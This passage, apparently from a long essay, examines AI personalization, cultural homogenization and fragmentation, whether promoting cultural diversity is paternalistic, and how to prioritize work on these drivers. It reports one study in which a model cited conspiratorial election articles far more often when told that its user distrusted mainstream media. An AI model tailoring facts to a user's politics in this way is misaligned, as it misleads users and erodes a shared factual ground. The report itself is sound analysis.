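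Full personalization preserves the whole gap, but only because each model imitates its user exactly. Someone who wanted help with the conventions of a business letter would get their own habits back. The gap never exceeds the original 60 points, so in these equations personalization can restore differences but not create new ones.

Thejaswi and colleagues ran simulations with 100 writers and ten features. After 200 rounds, diversity was about three times as high with full personalization as with none (0.171 against 0.057, measured by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between writers).

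### The price of monoculture

So far the writers' conformity has been held fixed. The paper also lets them choose how much to conform by weighing the benefit b of writing close to the model's norm, the cost c of departing from their own style, and the value θ they place on being different from other writers.

That last value depends on what everyone else does. When one writer moves toward the norm, the others have less to stand out from, and this includes writers who refuse to conform. Economists call such a cost to others an externality. If writers are alike in b, c and θ, the paper's results are:

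- λ that each writer chooses = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c)
- λ that is best for all = (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c)

Negative values of b − θ and b − 2θ count as zero. The formula for the best level subtracts θ twice because it also includes the value of one writer's distinctiveness to the others.

The *price of monoculture* is the diversity at the level of conformity that is best for the group, divided by the diversity at the level writers choose. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose a conformity of 2/3, although 1/2 would be best for the group. They therefore keep 1/3 of their distinctiveness instead of 1/2. Diversity is proportional to the square of that share, so the price is (1.5)², or 2.25.

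The price measures lost variety, not lost well-being. In the same example, the writers' own choices still give them 89% of the gain that the best level of conformity would bring over no conformity. If θ is zero, the price is 1, and convergence is useful standardization. How much the problem matters therefore depends on how highly people value distinctiveness, which the paper does not estimate from data. The paper also notes that people who read but don't write may benefit from varied writing, in which case the loss is larger. The formulas assume that each writer departs from the norm in an unrelated direction, which is probably untrue of writers from the same region or profession.

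### What a model of style leaves out

Whether two people write alike doesn't determine whether they discuss the same subjects, agree on the facts or share beliefs. The paper doesn't cover shared topics or truth. It treats being understood as closeness to the model's norm, which is weak evidence of whether two particular people understand each other.

*Filter Babel* (2026) considers an extreme case in which AI generates or reshapes everything a person reads and watches, for that person alone. It argues that people could keep using the same words while referring to experiences nobody else has had. This is speculation about a world with almost no shared media.

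*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a more ordinary problem, in which a model interprets the same vague term differently for different users. Suppose two neighbours agree to stop making noise at a "reasonable" hour, and one's assistant says this means ten o'clock while the other's says midnight. Each may then accuse the other of breaking the agreement. The paper also notes that loose terms let groups cooperate without settling their differences, so giving everyone the same definition can do harm too. A coalition for "fair rents" might split if an assistant told all its members exactly what the phrase meant.

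*An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) simulates people building shared knowledge through many small conversations. When they had more pieces of information to choose from, the population was more likely to split into clusters, each with its own common ground. If speakers also took silence as acceptance, most people ended up with unrelated ideas of what everyone knew. AI gives people more to choose from, but it is unclear whether real people behave like the simulated ones.

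### From Spotify to personalized chatbots

An early large test of personalization was an experiment Spotify ran in spring 2019 on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. All saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country.

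Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.9%, and it made each person's listening less varied while making the population's more varied. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the average entropy of the categories they heard was 11.5% lower, while a measure of the differences between listeners was 6.0% higher. Listening also spread more evenly over the 1,000 most popular podcasts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all podcasts get equal shares and close to 1 when one gets nearly everything, fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

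The 11.5% figure may partly reflect a change in who was listening, because personalization brought in many people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened anyway. The entropy of their listening fell by 0.070, which means about 7% fewer effective categories.

This is good evidence that a recommender can push individual and population diversity in opposite directions, but it does not show cultural drift. The effects shrank quickly or disappeared after the experiment. Exposure was also short, since the row vanished as soon as someone streamed or followed any podcast. An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found the opposite pattern: recommendations left individual choices at least as varied as before but made the population's choices less varied. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict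 to different algorithms, settings and measures. The comparisons also differed, since Spotify replaced a list of popular podcasts with personalized recommendations, while Lee and Hosanagar studied the introduction of a recommender.

Chatbots' answers also differ between users. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts. When the researchers queried the same models without user history, 93% of answers to a request for company recommendations included Tesla, compared with only 35% in people's own accounts. Laboratory tests may therefore exaggerate how alike chatbots' answers are in real use.

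In the same study, answers to factual questions also varied more, which is a reason for caution. On one medical question, users received all four possible answers, only one of which was right. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this doesn't show how common such errors are. A chat app also differs from direct access to a model in ways other than memory, and the models tested are now old.

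More personalized help may improve creative work too. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) found that personalization raised creativity scores among the top third of campaigns people made with AI. The paper treats this as a sign that personalization counters homogenization, but a campaign can score higher for creativity and still resemble the others.

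### Variety without a profile

An AI system can limit homogenization without using data about its users. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, had people write short stories and scientific hypotheses with different kinds of AI help. When everyone worked with the same model, the group's texts generally became more alike as more people used it. When the system instead drew from five models and a pool of invented personas, without any information about the users, most kinds of help reduced diversity less.

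Who wrote the final text also mattered. When the single model only suggested ideas and people did the writing, their hypotheses were more diverse than those of people writing alone, and their stories were only slightly less diverse.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate the diversity of a population in which a share x uses AI as

(1 − x)² × D(human) + x² × D(assisted) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between).

D(human) and D(assisted) are the average differences between texts within each group, and D(between) is the average difference between a text from one group and a text from the other. With invented values of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.65, diversity would rise slightly to 0.61 when a quarter of people used AI, then fall to 0.50 when everyone did. A few AI-assisted texts can add variety because they differ from what people write alone. Researchers who measured diversity early in adoption might find this gain and miss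 the later loss. The researchers here simulated adoption by mixing texts, so they did not observe who would choose AI in practice.

This approach suits stories and brainstorming, where a random suggestion does little harm. It works poorly for medical questions, and it can't give a Hakka speaker the right dialect. Those uses need some knowledge of the person or a shared standard of accuracy.

### Where to set the limits

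*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours "bounded personalization" with explicit diversity requirements, arguing that both a single model for everyone and unlimited tailoring carry risks.

An assistant could personalize its style but not its facts, explaining an election in simple words to one person and in technical terms to another while using the same evidence. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) shows that models do not separate style from facts on their own. Six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each question came with the same ten search results every time, and in some runs the model also received a short note about the user.

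A note that the user liked a certain publisher made the models 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite it among their first three sources. A note that the user was a Republican shifted the sources to the right, about as much as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Another note described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers citing an article with false or conspiratorial claims by 6.3 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such articles in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while OpenAI's models never cited them. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

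These were controlled trials, not records of real conversations, and a model may cite an article in order to criticize it. Still, a developer who wants to personalize only style will have to enforce the separation between style and content. The developer could have the model choose its sources and claims before it sees the user's profile, then use the profile only for wording, and could test whether this works with Hagar's paired trials, with and without the note. The rule needs exceptions, since a voter needs facts about her own district and a cook with a nut allergy needs different recipes.

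**Settings for communities.** A model could adapt to a group instead of an individual, so that members still have a style in common. The equations of Thejaswi and colleagues can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose one community has writers who prefer a feature in 80% and 60% of cases, another has writers who prefer it in 40% and 20%, and everyone's conformity is 0.5:

| Retrained model | First community | Second community | Gap between averages |
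|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 65%, 55% | 45%, 35% | 20 points |
| One for each community | 75%, 65% | 35%, 25% | 40 points |

Community models preserve the 40-point gap between the groups, but members of each group still become more alike, as the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10. This may be acceptable for a regional dialect whose speakers want a common standard. It is a poor fit for politics, where each community could end up not knowing what the other believes, and for people who belong to several communities.

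Using a group label to stand in for an individual can cause the stereotyping that appeared in the steering test. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that an assistant with little information may give just one answer per group. Asking users more questions can widen the range of answers, but each question takes up their time.

**Shared front pages.** A news app could show everyone the same two stories and personalize the other eight. Any two users would then have at least a fifth of the page in common, though they might not read it. In the Spotify experiment, personalized suggestions led 36% more people to try a podcast than lists of popular podcasts did. A fully shared page might give up that kind of benefit, and a few shared stories would give up less of it. Sharing makes more sense for an election or a flood warning than for music. Whoever picks the shared stories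 gains influence over every user, so deciding who gets to pick them is a political question.

According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT stores some memories because users ask it to and infers others by itself. A useful control would show users both kinds and which ones affected an answer. A button could also show the answer a user without a profile would get. This would help someone who suspects an assistant is flattering their politics, but like other optional settings, it would do little for people who see no reason to use it.

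The limits on personalization can differ by use. A lot of personalization is acceptable in style and entertainment, especially if people can switch it off. Explanations of public facts can vary too, but they need to share a common core of evidence.

### When fragmentation has gone too far

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes fragmentation at its worst as an archipelago of small subcultures, each with its own standards of evidence and none able to sustain a public world. It presents this as one of three possible futures. Researchers could look for signs of trouble long before that point.

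A larger catalogue reduces the overlap in what people watch even without personalization. If two people each pick 10 films at random from a catalogue of 100, they will have one film in common on average. If the catalogue has 1,000 films, they will have 0.1. Low overlap is therefore not enough to show that personalization is fragmenting culture, and the baseline should be people who choose from the same catalogue without personalization. The case for concern would be stronger if personalization reduced both the overlap and the variety each person came across, because people would then be losing shared references without gaining breadth.

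Tests of understanding would be more informative. Researchers could ask pairs of strangers to settle a practical dispute after preparing with either personalized assistants or a common one. If the pairs with personalized assistants misunderstood each other more often, and the difference grew over months of use, personalization would be damaging people's ability to understand each other, which they need. Researchers could also ask supporters of two parties to describe each other's views and check the descriptions against what the other side thinks.

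Personalization should not change the facts a chatbot gives in response to a question with a checkable answer. If two people with the same polling station ask when it closes and get different times because of their profiles, even one such case is a fault. It is also a fault if a chatbot is more likely to tell a distrustful user that an election was stolen.

For music, jokes and stories, it matters more whether people still have someone to share them with. Hakka speakers on a forum can enjoy references together even if no outsider understands them. But if AI makes a separate series for every viewer, no two people will have seen the same episode. Surveys could track this by asking people how much of what they watched or read in the past week they discussed with someone else.

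## Whether promoting cultural diversity through AI is paternalistic

A news app that gives everyone the same two stories, or a music app that moves a ghazal above a second pop ballad, shows some people things they would not have picked. When pass Culture made its recommendations more varied, users clicked on them over a third less often. A critic could say these users knew what they wanted, and the designers overrode their preferences for the users' supposed good.

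### The objection in premises

Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. People choose what they read, watch and listen to.
2. Overriding someone's choice for that person's own good is paternalistic.
3. Remedies that promote cultural diversity override people's choices for their own good.
4. Paternalistic measures need a special justification, beyond the fact that they do some good.

If all four premises hold, diversity remedies need a special justification. They could still have one, as many people think seat-belt laws do.

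The answer depends largely on how paternalism is defined. *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for the act is a belief that it will benefit that person. A remedy is therefore not paternalistic if it interferes with nobody's liberty or autonomy, if the people affected consent to it, or if there is another sufficient reason for it.

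Jonathan Quong uses a wider definition in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), where an act is paternalistic if someone tries to help you because they doubt that you can manage your own affairs well. The money that pass Culture gives young people takes no option away from them, so it does not meet Gerald Dworkin's first condition. Quong would ask why the government doesn't give them cash instead. The scheme is paternalistic by his definition if officials think teenagers would waste cash on trainers, but not if they want to keep bookshops and theatres open for everyone.

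The fourth premise is the least controversial when applied to adults. John Stuart Mill put the burden of proof on whoever interferes with an adult of sound mind, but reversed it for children.

### Rankings, clicks and what people want

People usually choose what to watch from a list that someone else has arranged. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea of "nudging" people without removing options, argue that any arrangement makes some choices more likely than others. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) points out that media services already nudge users toward particular stories and advertisements. If a ranking system put a ballad in second place because it keeps people listening, moving a ghazal there replaces one influence with another.

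This reply weakens the first premise, but it doesn't show which ranking is right or that a government is entitled to choose it. A listener who dislikes one app's ranking can try another app, whereas a law would cover them all. The reply also doesn't support removing songs or films, because an app has to put its songs in some order but doesn't have to leave any out.

Supporters of diversity remedies can also question whether clicks show what people want. Helberger and colleagues cite a representative survey of 1,400 people in the Netherlands, in which most respondents valued being broadly informed. A ranker that learns only from clicks may not detect this preference. Someone who wants to follow foreign news may still tap on celebrity stories when she is tired, so a more varied feed could help her do what she already wants. Gerald Dworkin calls such interference weak paternalism because it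 corrects people's means but accepts their ends, whereas strong paternalism corrects their ends too.

But people may tell an interviewer what sounds respectable. Someone can admire documentaries and still enjoy comedies more, and a designer who always trusts survey answers over clicks is correcting people's ends. Asking people to commit in advance avoids some of this guesswork. In a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises. A music app could likewise ask listeners whether they want more unfamiliar songs next month. Those who agree have consented, so the more varied feed is not paternalistic by Gerald Dworkin's definition. Those who refuse keep their old feed, which limits how much the app can change.

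### Costs to other people

A remedy is also not paternalistic if its purpose is to protect someone other than the person it restricts. Each writer who adopts a chatbot's style leaves everyone else with less variety, which is the harm that the term "price of monoculture" describes. Mill accepted harm to others as a reason to restrict adults, and this reason does not require anyone to judge what is good for the writer.

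Creators have an interest too. Helberger (2011), in *Diversity by design*, cites Philip Napoli and Sheea Sybblis, who want media law to pay more attention to whether speakers can reach an audience. When there is too much to choose from, a programme for a minority may never reach the people who would like it.

Future generations are a third group who could lose. "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985), by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, makes the best-known argument on their behalf. People inherit a cultural structure, including a shared language and artistic traditions, which makes some experiences possible and others not. Dworkin argued that each generation should keep this structure rich for the next. What future people want will depend on the culture they inherit, so asking what culture they want does not settle the matter. For example, if nobody teaches ghazal singing for forty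 years, people born later can't miss it or choose it.

Will Kymlicka, in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), values a culture as a context of choice, meaning that it gives people options and helps them see what those options are worth. This is a reason for a state to protect the culture's existence but not its present character. French-speaking Quebec, for example, became much less religious in the 1960s but remained a distinct culture. By this standard, a government may pay for an AI model that works in Hakka, but it may not make the model promote traditional Hakka family roles.

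The argument from effects on other people has limits, because making others worse off doesn't always wrong them. Someone who stops going to a jazz club makes it harder for the club to survive, but she owes it nothing. If conformity counted as harm in Mill's sense, a government could fine people for writing in clichés. The argument therefore supports paying for variety much better than it supports restricting people who don't contribute to it. Paying for variety still requires someone to judge that a richer culture is worth the money. John Rawls, quoted in *Public Funding of Controversial Art*, thought that people who want to advance the arts should rely on fair earnings and voluntary contributions. Ishikawa, in *芸術文化政策をめぐる政府の中立性の考察*, considers the tension between government neutrality and support for valuable art fundamental to cultural policy.

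Others accept that the state may aim at people's own good. *Perfectionism* (2022), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, defines political perfectionism as the view that the state may, or should, promote valuable ways of life and discourage worthless ones. Joseph Raz made this view compatible with liberalism, as his former student Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that people can direct their own lives only if they have an adequate range of good options, so a government that supplies such options makes them freer. He thought governments could use honours, grants and taxes to do this, but should use coercion only to prevent harm.

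Quong objects that a grant still expresses a judgement that citizens would spend their own money badly, and that the government funds it by taxing people who may disagree. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* replies that such taxation is an indirect form of coercion and can be justified. This reply is convincing for a Hakka model that costs each taxpayer a few cents, but weaker for a tax high enough to make a popular kind of entertainment unaffordable.

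### Preferences that AI has shaped

The most ambitious reply to the charge of paternalism is that people's satisfaction proves nothing if AI has already changed what they like. Sahoo concludes that public consultations, boycotts and elections can't be relied on to stop cultural loss, because all three depend on people noticing it.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person intending it. In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A listener whose app has played only polished pop for years may likewise find a traditional ghazal unpleasant. Her dislike is then weak evidence that she is better off without ghazals.

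But this reasoning could justify almost any intervention. If complaints are taken as evidence of loss, and contentment as evidence that people can no longer notice the loss, no evidence could count against the claim. Parents, schools and advertisers also shape preferences, so a ministry could use the same argument to ban foreign films or a new religion. The preferences that resulted from the intervention would be no more trustworthy, since a teenager who grows up with a folk-music quota and comes to love folk music may just have adapted to the quota.

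The fact that something shaped a preference therefore can't disqualify it. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) observes that many people hold fairly unreflective convictions and that the law inevitably helps to form them. In a passage quoted by ArtsJournal, Rawls holds people responsible for their tastes whether or not those tastes arose from their own choices. That seems too strict for someone whose writing assistant followed secret instructions to change her opinions.

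Elster's distinction between adapting and learning offers a middle course. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the available options change back, but one formed by experiencing both options tends to last. Researchers could give the pop listener several months of easy access to both kinds of music. If she still prefers pop, there is no good reason to overrule her. If she starts to enjoy ghazals, her earlier dislike may have come from what the app offered. The argument justifies at most giving her the wider choice for long enough to find out.

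### A scale from information to bans

A remedy needs a stronger justification the more it interferes. The table lists five examples from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | Example | What it takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A display of how politically balanced a reader's news has been | Nothing |
| Added option | A publicly funded Hakka chatbot | Nothing from users, though taxpayers pay |
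| Default | A diversity objective that users can switch off | The old list, for users who do nothing |
| Quota | A minimum share of European works in a streaming catalogue | Some of the company's freedom, and perhaps some other films |
| Ban | A ban on selling AI-written novels | The product, for every reader who wants it |

Helberger and colleagues describe a real version of the news display, from the Balance research project. Readers can ignore it, so the objection fails unless the display misleads them. The Hakka chatbot doesn't interfere with anyone's choice of chatbot either. It would be paternalistic only by Quong's definition, and only if the government funded the chatbot because it thought Hakka speakers chose badly. A more likely reason for the funding is that companies don't serve Hakka speakers.

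The default is harder to judge because it works on people who aren't paying attention. Helberger and colleagues follow Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen in classifying nudges by whether they make people reflect or work on automatic behaviour, and by whether people can see them. A list's order works mostly on automatic behaviour, since people tend to pick what comes first. Helberger and colleagues consider such a nudge acceptable if it is visible and people can reset it, choose another ranking or complain. They reject hidden manipulation of choices even when the aim is diversity. A platform would fail their test if it secretly gave variety more weight or secretly tuned its feed to keep people watching.

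EU law already requires streaming services to reserve at least 30% of their catalogues for European works and to give those works prominence. The rule binds the company, and a viewer can ignore every European film on offer. If lawmakers wanted only to improve viewers' taste, the quota would still be what Gerald Dworkin calls impure paternalism, in which the law restricts one group to protect another that accepts the risk. Supporting European film-makers is a separate purpose and a better defence of the quota.

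A quota on what each person's home screen shows would be more intrusive, because the films it required would replace others the viewer might prefer. In 2013 a committee of the UK House of Lords concluded that diversity policy could take account of what people consume, but should intervene only in what is on offer. The boundary between the two is not sharp, since EU countries can already require electronic TV guides to give public broadcasters a prominent place, which affects both what viewers can find and what they watch.

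The charge of paternalism is strongest against a ban on AI-written novels. A reader who buys a novel with a clear AI label knows what she is getting, so stopping her for her own good would be strong paternalism. A government might instead ban such novels to protect human writers' incomes, but it could protect them with less interference by making AI companies pay writers for the use of their books. A ban on secretly manipulative chatbots is easier to defend, because their users have not knowingly chosen to be manipulated. Even soft paternalists, who allow interference only to ensure that people act knowingly and voluntarily, could accept some version of it.

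### Who may decide what counts as diverse

Even a justified quota requires someone to choose the percentage and the categories. Helberger thinks that governments probably should not make the final decision about what is diverse enough, and that dictating search results would almost certainly be unconstitutional. But the European Court of Human Rights has held that protecting freedom of expression may require governments to take positive measures, and Helberger argues that helping people find diverse media could be one of them.

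UNESCO's 2005 Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions affirms governments' sovereign right to adopt cultural policies, including subsidies and support for public broadcasting. But its first guiding principle makes diversity depend on human rights and on individuals' ability to choose cultural expressions. The convention therefore supports adding options more clearly than removing them. The United States voted against it, partly out of concern that governments would use it to restrict trade and the flow of information.

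### Sahoo's index and citizen assemblies

Sahoo proposes to give the decision to citizens and to base it on measurement. His Cultural Human Influence Index combines four scores between 0 and 1:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity.

The weights add up to 1. Production is the share of people's attention that goes to human-made work. Selection is the share of decisions about what to promote that humans meaningfully oversee, adjusted for each channel's reach. Participation is the share of social time people spend with other people instead of AI. Diversity is the entropy of AI-made culture divided by the entropy of human-made culture, capped at 1.

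Suppose a country's four equally weighted scores are 0.90, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.85 (all invented), which gives an index of 0.75. If diversity fell from 0.85 to 0.55 while selection rose from 0.30 to 0.60, the index would not change, although AI-made culture had become much narrower. Sahoo's plan partly guards against this by checking each score separately. If any score falls by more than a set number of points within a year, regulators must review the cause, and the companies bear the burden of proof.

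That rule can miss slow drift. With a limit of 5 points, production could fall by 4 points a year, from 0.90 to 0.50 in a decade, without triggering a review. An absolute minimum for each score would fix this. Sahoo proposes one for diversity, which he calls a diversity floor. It is looser than it sounds because it compares entropies, and entropy is the logarithm of the effective number. If human music has an effective number of 40 genres, AI music would score 0.9 with about 28. Comparing effective numbers directly would give 0.7. The floor would also weaken if AI made human culture less varied, since human culture is the baseline. Sahoo acknowledges this and proposes recalibrating the floor.

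The scores can also fall when people benefit. Someone who practises Hakka with an AI tutor lowers the participation score, even if the practice later helps her talk to her grandmother. And a company could raise its selection score by paying staff to overrule the ranker occasionally, because Sahoo counts oversight as meaningful only if people use their power to override.

Permanent citizen assemblies would set the weights and limits. A lottery would choose their members, with guaranteed places for groups such as Indigenous peoples and linguistic minorities. Their decisions would bind regulators, subject to court review, and rules that applied across communities would need more than a simple majority. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release, and companies would have to show that these systems were culturally safe. Since assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles, the approval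 requirement could amount to a temporary ban. Sahoo offers a proof that an application does no cultural harm while it waits for approval, but this is true of any banned product, and the wait also withholds any benefits the application would bring.

Sahoo acknowledges several weaknesses. Asking what a community values can freeze a culture whose members disagree and change their minds. Organized interests could take over an assembly, and many countries lack the administrative capacity to run one. He wants seats to reflect a community's "cultural stake" instead of its number of voters but doesn't say how to measure that stake, so whoever defines it will influence the result.

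The deepest problem follows from Sahoo's own argument. If AI has shaped people's preferences so thoroughly that they can't recognize the loss, an assembly chosen by lottery will have the same blind spot. Sahoo proposes consulting the assembly before a new system is released, but recommenders and chatbots have been in use for years. An assembly might also vote to welcome AI companions even though that lowers the index. Sahoo would respect the vote but keep it reversible, and admits that the tension has no clean resolution. If officials could dismiss such a vote as a product of AI influence, the assembly would have no real authority.

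### The danger of state power over culture

Kulveit and colleagues, who share much of Sahoo's concern about AI, warn that letting states steer culture could make matters worse. A government that decides which cultural expression is acceptable gains power over how citizens understand the world, including the government itself. Suppose a ministry sets diversity rules for every news feed and classifies pro-government outlets as under-represented. Voters would then see more of those outlets in the feeds they depend on when deciding whether to remove the government.

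Giving citizens more control over the state is not a complete answer, according to Kulveit and colleagues, because a more responsive state is also more exposed to harmful changes in culture. Citizen assemblies have the same problem, but they are still safer than a ministry acting alone if their members change regularly, their reasons are public and courts can overturn their decisions.

It would also help to have an independent statistics office publish the measurements and a separate assembly choose the rules, which would expire unless a later assembly renewed them. Governments should prefer measures that don't require officials to judge individual works or viewpoints. Letting people choose their own ranker meets that standard, as does a grant scheme that funds many providers and leaves editorial decisions to them, provided that ministers don't pick the recipients. Ministerial control is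 also a problem in the governance of public models.

Such limits make remedies slower and weaker, which could be harmful if a loss is hard to reverse. When most of a language's fluent speakers are over seventy, ten years is too long to wait for better measurements. That is a good reason to pay for teachers, recordings and a usable language model now, but doing so doesn't require giving the government control over anyone's feed.

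## Which driver is most tractable and which is most neglected

A government that pays for Hakka teachers, recordings and a language model has less money left for auditing ranking algorithms or taking a platform to court. Choosing which driver to address means comparing how much harm each one does, how far extra effort would reduce that harm, and how much effort the driver already gets.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

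A common method for making such choices comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. According to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, Holden Karnofsky first developed the method around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. It splits the value of extra money into three ratios:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
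- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in effort
- neglectedness = % increase in effort / extra euro

Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra euro. For example, if the world spends €20 million a year on a problem, an extra €1 million is a 5% increase. If each 1% increase solves 0.1% of the problem, the extra million solves 0.5% of it. The same million would increase a €1 billion budget by only 0.1%.

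The formula usually comes with an assumption about returns. *Concave and convex altruism* derives the formula by assuming that progress grows with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling solves the same share of the problem. Going from €1 million to €2 million then achieves as much as going from €100 million to €200 million. Under the same assumption, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100. A problem ten times less tractable than a typical one would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the money, to match the progress that the typical problem makes with one doubling.

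80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that the method can count the same thing twice when used informally. A funder might call machine preference tractable because so few people have worked on it that easy wins remain, then give it more points for being neglected. The formula avoids this by defining tractability as the progress that a given percentage increase in resources would achieve.

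*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in rough calculations of importance, tractability and neglectedness, describes estimates that measure importance broadly and effort narrowly. Someone could count every loss of cultural variety as the problem, but count only researchers who use the words "cultural drift" as the effort. That would leave out language teachers, arts councils and the engineers who maintain recommenders. There can also be a limit to what an approach can achieve. For example, no amount of spending on watermarks will stop people from picking up a chatbot's style.

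The assumption of diminishing returns has drawn the most serious criticism. Broi argues in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that it could lead donors to ignore changes that need a critical mass of effort. In his example, two donors each choose between a quick project and an institutional reform. The quick project produces 0.6 if one donor supports it and 1 if both do. The reform produces 2 if both support it and nothing otherwise. Donors who each look for the best use of their own money will pick the quick project and achieve half of what they could have. A lawsuit that runs out of money before trial, or a language model that nobody finishes training, is like the reform with one supporter.

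Broi concedes that returns may diminish even when the outcome is all-or-nothing. Donors seldom know where the threshold lies, so they have to consider how much their money raises the chance of reaching it, and each additional euro may raise that chance by less. But *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that even if returns diminish everywhere, the next euro won't necessarily do more good on a neglected problem, because the early money may achieve little there.

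One commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* thinks the informal version is best suited to ruling problems out. It is sensible to expect no more than that from it for cultural drift, because most of the numbers are missing.

### Who is working on what

The available figures cover AI safety in general much better than they cover culture. The entries in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of grant-makers from mid-2026, total about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and several of the 2026 figures are extrapolations. The list omits governments and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. It doesn't describe culture as a priority for any funder, although Jaan Tallinn, who finances one of the funds, supports labelling requirements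 and liability laws.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, about 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The 2022 estimate was 400. Readers objected that the count misses academics outside self-described safety organizations and includes too many people at broader institutes. A researcher at one institute listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count.

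The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its Alignment Project has made its first 60 grants and has £27 million in total. About £5.6 million of that comes from OpenAI, which says the project's topics range from computational complexity to cognitive science. Work on goal-directed influence probably benefits most from this money, since research on alignment, security and hidden objectives bears on it. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so the money may not continue at this rate.

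AISI defines alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Protecting users from a model's owner falls largely outside that definition, so this remedy is neglected even though the field is well funded. A funder who looked only at total alignment funding would conclude that deliberate influence needs no more money. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* recommends treating such a neglected part as a distinct problem, with separate estimates of its importance and funding.

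Shared model biases get some attention through pluralistic alignment, though much less. Wu and Bodhwani found 70 works on or near the subject up to 14 October 2026. Only 29 both stated which kind of pluralism they aimed for and defined it using evidence about real people's views. Four of those dealt with Overton pluralism, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers, and none of the four studied it for a particular country or social group. The survey is not exhaustive, and it counts papers rather than money or staff. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supports a project directed by Sydney Levine on building a plurality of human values into AI decisions.

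Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, suggest why this work remains small. Ordinary tests average scores over many people, and developers often filter out examples on which raters disagree, so a model that ignores disagreement can still score well. In a pilot with 91 invented prompts and four models, only 13.7% of the answers properly handled a conflict between values, a disagreement between the people affected or a lack of necessary information. The pilot is too small and artificial to rank models, but the explanation is plausible, because a developer has little reason to fund a remedy if leaving it out doesn't lower any score.

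Blind selection has no category of its own in the staffing analysis. Most of the work on it is what 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort, or work done for another purpose. Engineers at Netflix, Pinterest and YouTube, for example, improve rankers to help their companies. 80,000 Hours usually accounts for indirect effort under tractability rather than neglectedness, because an outsider will find that the companies have already tried many of the good ideas. However, companies have little reason to study what happens outside their own apps, where musicians copy what the ranker promoted and the next generation of models trains on the resulting songs.

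Most work on commercial pressure is legal enforcement or publicly funded AI, so research grants are a poor guide to it. The staffing analysis puts the European AI Office at 50 people, but that is an outside estimate and excludes the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. The cases against TikTok and Meta show that enforcement is active, though they concern compulsive use and health. The funding figures for the public AI projects Apertus, GPT-NL and Current AI can't meaningfully be added, because they are an estimate of computing costs, a starting budget and a set of pledges, respectively. The money pays for translation and office work as well as any cultural work.

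Philanthropic funding for bringing the humanities into AI is small by comparison. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports just over $18 million in first grants from Humanity AI, which pools money from several foundations. That is about 1% of the expected AI safety total for 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for policy research at the AI Now Institute among the awards, so the cultural part must be smaller.

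On this evidence, the most neglected driver is probably the part of blind selection that operates between systems, which consists of machine preference and retraining on whatever earlier systems promoted. Work on rankers within one app is not neglected. This judgement is tentative because these lists could miss a large grant programme or a team inside a company.

### Judging tractability

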